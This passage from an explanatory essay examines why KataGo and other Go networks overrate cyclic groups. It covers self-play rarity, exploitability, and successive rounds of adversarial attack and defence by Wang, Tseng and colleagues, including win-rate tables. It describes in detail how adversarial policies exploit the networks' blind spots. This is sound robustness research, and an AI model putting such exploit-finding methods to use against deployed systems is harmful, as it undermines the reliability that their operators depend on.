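Those rings would also differ a lot from one another. In a comment under *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, Wu lists some of the ways:

- The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none, and an eye may or may not depend on the ring being closed.
- Its stones may be solidly or loosely connected.
- The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled.
- The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, making eyes of its own, or both.

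These features alone give 90 combinations. Spread evenly, 1,300 games would provide about 14 examples of each, and 130 games would provide fewer than two. Wu points out that ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play explores them reasonably well. In his view, too little of what the network learns from these races carries over to rings.

### How little the error costs in training

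Training adjusts the value head to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions were. If the network gave the eventual winner a probability $p$, the loss for that position is $-\ln p$. Suppose the network gives the winner only a 1% chance because it overrates the loser's ring. The loss is then 4.6. A network that judged the ring correctly might give the winner 90%, for a loss of 0.1. If the ring affects a quarter of the positions in the game, learning to judge rings would reduce the average loss over all training by

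$$\Delta L = f \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (4.6 - 0.1)$$

where $f$ is the share of games with a misjudged ring. The last column of the table shows an improvement in ordinary play that would reduce the loss by the same amount.

| Share of games | Reduction in average loss | Equivalent change in the winner's probability, in every position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011 | From 60% to 60.07% |
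| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00011 | From 60% to 60.007% |

The assumptions are rough, but a tiny improvement in ordinary play would clearly help the network as much as learning to judge rings. The benefit of learning to judge rings may be even smaller because, as lightvector notes, many rings that the faulty method is expected to misjudge are alive anyway, and calling those safe does no harm.

Wang and colleagues measured the same kind of loss in games against the original cyclic adversary. In games that KataGo lost with 4,096 visits, its loss stayed above the usual self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only in the last 40 to 50 moves. The error therefore adds a lot to the loss in games against the adversary, but such games hardly ever occur in self-play.

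Even with a small benefit, the network might learn the correct method given enough training, if that method were easy to learn. A game in which the network is confidently wrong about a ring pushes it strongly towards a different answer. KataGo's training on who owns each point also adds direct feedback about the ring's stones, which the calculation leaves out. The rarity explanation therefore depends partly on Wu's view that the correct method is harder to learn.

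Wu suspects that rarity also explains an error that doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give up two stones when KataGo couldn't immediately recapture, because recapturing would have repeated an earlier position of the whole board, which a rule called superko forbids. Wu says similar shapes are fairly common and usually harmless, and that the version of superko in use makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. When he changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, although its inputs mark moves that superko forbids.

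### When both players overrate the ring

The calculation so far assumes that a misjudged ring gets captured and the result exposes the mistake. In self-play, this may often not happen. If KataGo overrates rings whichever player owns them, as Wu argues in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, both sides will play elsewhere, and the ring will still be on the board when the game ends. KataGo trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go. These rules count all uncaptured stones as alive, so the recorded result supports the original misjudgement.

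This is an inference from how self-play works, and nobody has traced it through KataGo's game records. It does follow from what the value head learns to predict:

$$V(s) \approx P(\text{win from position } s \mid \text{both players play like KataGo})$$

Suppose 100 self-play games each contain a ring that a good attacker could capture, but KataGo captures only five of them. Predicting a 95% chance of survival for each ring would be correct in self-play but badly wrong against a good attacker. Training would reward this misjudgement in 95 games and penalise it in five.

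Adding positions with rings improved KataGo's judgement, as we would expect if rings are merely rare in self-play. KataGo was still playing against itself, and the added positions would have done little if it always left rings alone, so the blind spot can't be complete. Starting with a ring already on the board probably helped, because search can find a capture that is only a few moves away. A poster in the forum thread where gennan described a 5 kyu player's attack expects the learning to spread backwards over successive networks, from the final capture to earlier positions.

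Ordinary self-play probably exposes the error occasionally too. Another post in *Potential rank inflation*, apparently also by Wu, says that a network that hasn't learned a concept makes mistakes in both directions at least some of the time. For example, self-play programs sometimes chase a group in a ladder that doesn't work or try to escape one that does. KataGo may likewise attack a ring now and then.

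Rarity can explain the error in Ju and colleagues' network, since Wu thinks professional games contain too few rings to train on. The error can't come from a shared blind spot, because strong human players know that a ring can die.

### Why self-play can miss a winning attack

Some idealised forms of self-play lead to strategies that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues cite work going back to fictitious play, a method that George Brown published in 1951. In each round, each player finds the best reply to the average of the opponent's play so far.

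Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. A player who replies only to the opponent's last choice cycles from rock to paper to scissors forever. If players reply to all of the opponent's past choices, they still rotate, but the share of each choice approaches one third, and no opponent can beat that mixture in the long run.

KataGo's training differs from fictitious play in two ways. First, KataGo mostly plays against its current self, and earlier opponents are represented only by the games still in its training window. Second, fictitious play requires the best possible reply, but KataGo finds its moves with a limited search guided by its own network. Finding the best reply to KataGo means considering every possible way to play, so that reply would exploit cyclic groups even if none had ever appeared in training. KataGo's search, however, spends little time on moves that its network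 rates as bad.

Researchers call the amount that the best reply can gain a player's exploitability. If the players take turns with each colour, it is

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} W(\pi', \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $W(\pi', \pi)$ is the win rate of strategy $\pi'$ against strategy $\pi$. An unexploitable player scores zero, and one that some opponent always beats scores one half. The original cyclic adversary's 97.3% win rate at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.47.

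The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary. This loop is like rock-paper-scissors, and no single scale of playing strength can represent it. Czarnecki and others argued in 2020 that such loops become less common in games like Go as players improve. Wang and colleagues found one that includes a program well above human level. But any exploitable weakness could create such a loop, so we can't conclude from the loop alone that self-play caused the error.

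Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration and leaves training stuck in a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change in its play, although a large change might win easily. Attacking a ring may require such a large change. Suppose it takes five unusual moves, each with a 10% chance of being played. The full sequence would come up once in 100,000 attempts. If self-play did find it, training would reward it heavily, since the opponent would be KataGo itself, which is vulnerable to the attack. But attempts that stop after two or three moves would mostly waste those moves, so training would discourage them.

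An experiment by Tseng and colleagues supports this. They started an adversary from KataGo's own network and trained it to beat a frozen copy. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had made clear progress. A network that already played superhuman Go had more trouble finding a winning attack than one that started from random settings. They tried this only once, though, and the win rate might have risen later.

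*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, points out that the two players in self-play are always at the same level, so the opposition gets harder as the network improves. This makes self-play an efficient way to learn, but it may also be why cyclic groups rarely form.

If the weakness comes from training against identical opponents, more varied opponents should help. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a population of different strategies, which might discover the cyclic attack and remove the weakness without anyone adding positions by hand.

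### The Flying Dagger

Self-play also leaves gaps in openings that people play. Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger is a joseki, an established sequence of corner moves. Some of its variations require unusual moves, and a player who misses them falls behind. KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger until its developers added many variations to its training by hand. According to Tseng and colleagues, 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from specially chosen positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. In *Potential rank inflation*, a poster who appears to be Wu warns that KataGo's smaller networks can still judge the Flying Dagger very badly, because only the larger ones have trained on the corrections.

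Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without these positions because they didn't have them. The program mishandled the Flying Dagger opening in its loss to Ryan Li, and Li agreed to avoid that opening in the game the program won. Two games don't prove much, but the transformer seems to have developed the same weakness as early KataGo without learning from any of KataGo's games. This suggests that the weakness comes from self-play more than from convolution.

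The Flying Dagger doesn't involve a large ring, so double counting around one can't explain why programs misplay it. They probably get little practice in its difficult variations because they prefer other moves early in the opening. But lack of practice explains this failure more easily than the failure with rings, because the Flying Dagger is notoriously hard for people too, whereas almost any amateur can save a ring.

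### What rarity leaves unexplained

Rarity can explain why training doesn't correct the error, but not why the error takes this form. KataGo mostly overrates cyclic groups, and with great confidence, whereas a network that had merely seen few examples might be unsure about them, or overrate some and underrate others. Something in KataGo's method for ordinary groups must produce this confident answer when the stones form a closed loop. Double counting would produce it, but another faulty shortcut might too.

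The shared blind spot may partly explain why KataGo overrates rings. If both players overrate a ring, neither attacks it, and it counts as alive at the end. If both underrate it, the opponent still has to capture it for it to count as dead, and a failed capture reveals the mistake. Self-play should therefore correct underrating more readily than overrating. But this would apply to any unusual group, so it doesn't explain why KataGo misjudges closed loops in particular.

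Rarity also doesn't explain why the network generalises less well than people do. Someone who has learned to count each liberty once doesn't need to see thousands of rings to count a ring's liberties correctly. In *Potential rank inflation*, Wu writes that after a game, people consider alternative moves, look for the key mistakes and ask why the game turned out as it did, while a network trained in the style of AlphaZero learns only from the moves and the result.

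The network also evaluates each position without using anything the search has already found. Wu compares this to asking a professional to analyse a game while erasing their memory every half second. If a search finds that a ring is about to die, the network can't use that result when it evaluates the next position, and can only learn from it later, in training.

Wu also notes that people can need repetition. An amateur might practise an unfamiliar idea, play several hundred games in which it never comes up, and then miss it when it does. So people may differ from the network less than the comparison suggests, although the amateur would probably recognise the original practice problem at once.

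The rarity of cyclic groups matters only because the network learned something that works on ordinary groups but fails on cyclic ones. If it had learned from ordinary groups to count every liberty and eye exactly once, it could judge cyclic groups correctly without training on any. A user in lightvector's forum thread suggests training KataGo on toroidal Go, where the board's opposite edges join and cyclic groups reportedly come up more often. This would make them common in training without anyone choosing positions by hand. If the network then also judged cyclic groups correctly on a normal board, that would be good evidence that the error depends on their rarity.

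## What happened when cyclic groups were added to training

If self-play produces too few cyclic groups, the obvious remedy is to add more to training. KataGo's developers and Tseng and colleagues have both tried this, and their results help to separate the explanations. If rarity is the whole cause, a network that trains on enough cyclic groups should learn to judge them in general, including kinds it has never seen, just as it can judge ordinary groups in unfamiliar shapes. If the network tends to learn a faulty rule, such as one that counts the same eye twice, it may keep the rule and learn exceptions to it. It should then improve on cyclic groups like those in its training but keep misjudging others.

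A partial improvement is hard to interpret without knowing how many cyclic groups the network saw in training. If it saw only a few, more examples might have fixed the remaining errors.

### KataGo's added positions

In December 2022, Wu added positions based on the original cyclic adversary's strategy to KataGo's self-play. The rings were dying in some of these positions but not in others. If every ring had been dying, the network could have learned that surrounded rings are always dead, which is also wrong. Only 0.08% of games started from these positions, which would be fewer than 50 of the roughly 58,000 new games a day now listed on KataGo's training site. Wu later added more positions as online players found other rings that fooled the program.

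The original cyclic adversary then lost all 400 of its games against a network with this training at 1,600 visits. The improvement came mainly from the network itself rather than from search. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that without any search, the May 2023 network beat the adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, whereas the mid-2022 network had always lost. The network had also learned something broader than the answers to particular positions, because it could now win complete games against an opponent it hadn't trained against.

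### How the attack came back

Wang and colleagues responded by training the original adversary further, this time against the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise against KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. Each time, the new adversary found a ring that worked:

- The side-ring adversary, trained against the May 2023 network, moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.
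- The fixed-shape adversary, trained against networks up to December 2023, built almost the same small group inside the ring in every game.
- The large-ring adversary, trained against the May 2024 network, made the ring bigger and more oblong.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | 1 | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Side-ring | 4,096 | 47% |
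| May 2023 | Side-ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Fixed-shape | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Fixed-shape | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Fixed-shape | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, Wu added more positions to KataGo's training, this time from the fixed-shape adversary's games. That adversary's win rate then fell from 65% to 3%, much faster than the original adversary's had fallen after December 2022. He also added positions from the attack in which KataGo gives up two stones for nothing, and that attack then won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Adding examples clearly works against an attack that doesn't change.

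The large-ring adversary needed 293 GPU-days of extra training to beat the May 2024 network, compared with 1,098 for the fixed-shape adversary. These figures are a poor measure of how well KataGo was protected. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the fixed-shape adversary's training schedule was needlessly slow and that it happened to reach a shape that was hard to improve.

The large-ring adversary could also beat older networks. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the fixed-shape adversary that had trained to beat that network. KataGo was already weak against large rings before February 2024, and training on the fixed shape had left that weakness in place rather than causing it.

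Even so, there are signs that the training made KataGo harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues think the fixed-shape adversary used the same inside group so consistently because fewer shapes still worked. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with that adversary's attack, according to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website.

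In the game he won, Pelrine had to distract KataGo at the end. His move 277 filled one of the ring's liberties and threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring. KataGo would have lost the whole ring by connecting the tail, and it avoided that mistake. After Pelrine captured the tail, KataGo could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere. The network, or at least its search, seems to have handled one danger to the ring and then missed a different one two moves later.

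Pelrine had less trouble with the large ring. He beat the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failures, though by then he had more practice.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's added positions were such a small part of its training that the network might have needed more of them. Tseng and colleagues used far more in a separate experiment. They started with KataGo's mid-2022 network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary as the attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When the victim's win rate stopped rising, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat it.

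The share of games played against the adversary was more than 200 times the initial share of KataGo's training games that started from ring positions. The comparison isn't exact, because KataGo's games started with a ring already on the board, while the games against the adversary started from an empty board.

In each round, the victim soon learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and could still beat the earlier ones. The defence would have looked successful if the adversaries had stopped changing. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the attacks.

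The ninth adversary, which the victim never trained against, won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This adversary had trained against opponents using at most 512 visits, so its cyclic groups still won games against more than a hundred times as much search as it had faced in training.

The victim relied heavily on search even against adversaries it had trained on. In the last round of defence, it won about 97% of its training games at 300 visits per move. At 8 visits, its win rate against the same adversary was only 49% at the start of the round and 74% at the end. Rarity alone does not easily explain this, because the victim had plenty of practice against these rings.

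Tseng and colleagues, however, set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, to a tenth of KataGo's default. At the default rate, the victim's play got much worse at first. The victim had also already trained for nearly 12 billion steps, and the nine rounds added only 256 million. Small changes to a trained network probably tend to correct its existing method rather than replace it. A network trained on many rings from the beginning might learn to judge them properly, but this experiment doesn't test that.

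The defence also left the final victim weaker than the original KataGo network, which won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

### Attackers that had not taken part

The ninth adversary was developed from a series of earlier attackers that had adapted to each version of the victim. To test the final victim against attackers without that history, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries directly against it. One started from an early version of the original adversary that captured large groups but hadn't yet switched to rings, and it still ended up using a ring.

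This adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. It passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit KataGo. But it won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits. The other adversary, which started from the finished original adversary, similarly won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

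At 4,096 visits, these are large improvements over the untreated network, which lost almost every game to the original adversary. The victim was clearly harder to beat when it searched, but we can't conclude that 4,096 visits made it safe, since the ninth adversary won most of its games at that setting. Tseng and colleagues point out that adversaries sometimes make little progress for hundreds of GPU-days and then improve suddenly, so an attack that failed might have succeeded with more training.

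*Iterated adversarial training*, also on the project's website, describes how the first of these adversaries gets the victim to build an unusual ring, a long one containing several bamboo joints, which the adversary surrounds. In a bamboo joint, two stones side by side face two more across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two empty points between the pairs, the owner plays on the other, so the opponent can't normally separate them.

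Finally, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. The victim connects it, which would usually be a good move, but here it lets the adversary capture the entire ring on the next turn. The victim could instead have taken one of the many adversary stones that were also one move from capture.

The stones on either side of a bamboo joint don't touch, so this is another ring where double counting could happen only if the counts can cross gaps.

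### How the rings changed

All the adversaries in the nine-round experiment captured rings, but they differed mainly in what they put inside them. Tseng and colleagues describe these changes:

| Round | What the adversary did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Kept a small living group inside and got the victim to give its ring an eye |
| 2 | Built a very large group inside |
| 4 to 6 | Let the victim invade its territory and cut off a small group at the edge, which ended up inside the ring |
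| 7 | Used an inside group with ko fights, usually two or three |
| 8 | Usually used one ko and varied the shape more |
| 9 | Tried two kos, then settled on a small diamond of stones |

The first change is relevant to the eye version of double counting. The original attack didn't depend on giving the ring an eye, but the first adversary to face a victim trained against that attack did. Training may have made the victim better at judging a ring's liberties while it still counted an eye twice, which would fit Wu's hypothesis. However, the adversary also began keeping a living group inside the ring in the same round, and later adversaries succeeded with other changes, so the eye may have mattered less than this explanation implies.

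Size doesn't explain the pattern by itself either. If the victim had learned to judge small rings but not larger ones, we would expect the rings to keep growing. KataGo's official networks did fall to a larger ring in 2024, but the ninth adversary used a small ring, around a group close to the smallest possible. A square ring around a four-stone diamond can have as few as sixteen stones, as in the earlier example of double counting.

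The side-ring attack is also puzzling, because moving a ring shouldn't by itself make it unfamiliar to a convolutional network. But moving it from a corner to a side also changes how many of its stones are near an edge and where the surrounding groups can live, and those differences may explain the result.

The changes make little difference to human players. The usual defence, capturing the weak group inside first, still works against the ninth adversary and the large-ring adversary, whatever the group's shape. Tseng and colleagues think an amateur would find a correct defence virtually every time, and that someone who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat the others.

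### One idea or many cases

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks never learned what a cyclic group is, despite training on many games that one decided. A player who understands cyclic groups treats the ring as one group, counts its liberties once and checks whether it can capture anything before they run out. This method works whatever the shape of the group inside, though the shape may change the count. If the victim had learned such a method, a new inside group shouldn't have restored the adversary's win rate.

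Wu interprets the changing shapes differently. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, Branwen asked whether the attacks all exploit the same flaw or completely different ones. Wu replied that the bamboo-joint attack and the attack on the transformer are still cyclic attacks, and that the particular variety an adversary finds probably doesn't mean much. Once an adversary has found a ring that wins, training does little to make it look for others. He thinks the networks have a huge number of flaws in how they judge rings, and that each adversary finds one or two of them more or less by chance.

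In Go Magic's interview, Wu explains why there would be so many variations. Even without a ring, the outcome of a capturing race depends on which liberties the groups share, whether the opponent needs extra moves before filling a liberty, and the size of any eyes. There may be a ko, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. Players have rules of thumb, such as "big eye beats small eye", but these have exceptions. Wu notes that some races are difficult even for professionals who have studied them for a lifetime. Rings add more variations, and a few thousand games can't cover them.

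Wu's account fits the history of the attacks well. It explains how training can fix KataGo's mistakes in most of the known positions and still leave enough others for the next adversary to exploit. It also explains why the large-ring adversary could beat older networks, if large rings were one of many cases that KataGo had never learned. In the nine-round experiment, too, an adversary that beat one victim could also beat all the earlier ones, which suggests that training removed flaws without creating many new ones.

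But the number of cases matters only if the network has to learn them separately. People face the same variety and don't need thousands of examples, as Wu acknowledges. The adversaries also win in positions where one ordinary capture would have saved the ring, not in the races that professionals find hard. A network with even a roughly correct general method should find that capture, so Tseng and colleagues have the better argument here. Wu's view is more useful for predicting what will happen next. Another round of examples will probably fix another part of the problem.

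On both readings, what the networks learn about one ring carries over poorly to others. This is roughly what we would expect if the networks kept a faulty rule and learned exceptions to it. If training had replaced double counting with a correct count, the networks should have improved on rings of every size together, whatever was inside them. The explanation also fits the activation study, in which ring training mostly changed KataGo's later layers.

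However, other faulty rules would lead to the same pattern. A network that mistakes the ring for a group with two eyes for some other reason could also learn exceptions one at a time. Researchers could test this by taking a large ring that the May 2024 network overrates and replacing one stone to break it, while keeping the liberties the same. If the error disappears, the large-ring attack probably exploits the same fault as the original attack. If the error remains, the large-ring attack may exploit a different weakness that happens to involve a ring.

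### KataGo since 2024

In May 2024, KataGo began releasing larger, stronger networks than those Tseng and colleagues had attacked. The researchers chose the older design because their software couldn't run the new one without further work. The 56% win rate therefore applies to the strongest network of its size at the time, and the larger networks may have done better.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that a network from late 2024 may lack some fixes for blind spots, because developers were still working on them through 2025. It doesn't specify whether the fixes included cyclic groups. It adds that a small six-block network may be especially weak with very large groups and capturing races, which Go networks in general already have trouble with.

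KataGo's release notes from August 2024 to *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) cover mostly software changes and don't mention cyclic groups. An experimental setting added in October 2025 could help people who analyse positions with these groups. It lets KataGo store a good move found deep in a variation, so that it is more likely to find the same tactic when the user steps back to an earlier position. This partly addresses Wu's complaint that the network can't use what a search has just found. But the setting is off by default, and it doesn't change how the network evaluates cyclic groups.

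KataGo officially released its first transformers on 29 July 2026 and prepared to switch self-play to them in late August. By mid-September, its developers thought training problems were probably keeping the transformers from reaching their full strength. In their updates, the developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient but don't say how well the networks judge cyclic groups. Attention might help, though in Ju and colleagues' mixed network it reduced the error without eliminating it.

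In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, and he credits the added examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every kind of ring. He expects the network to fail if the ring is large enough and the fight around it has the wrong combination of features.
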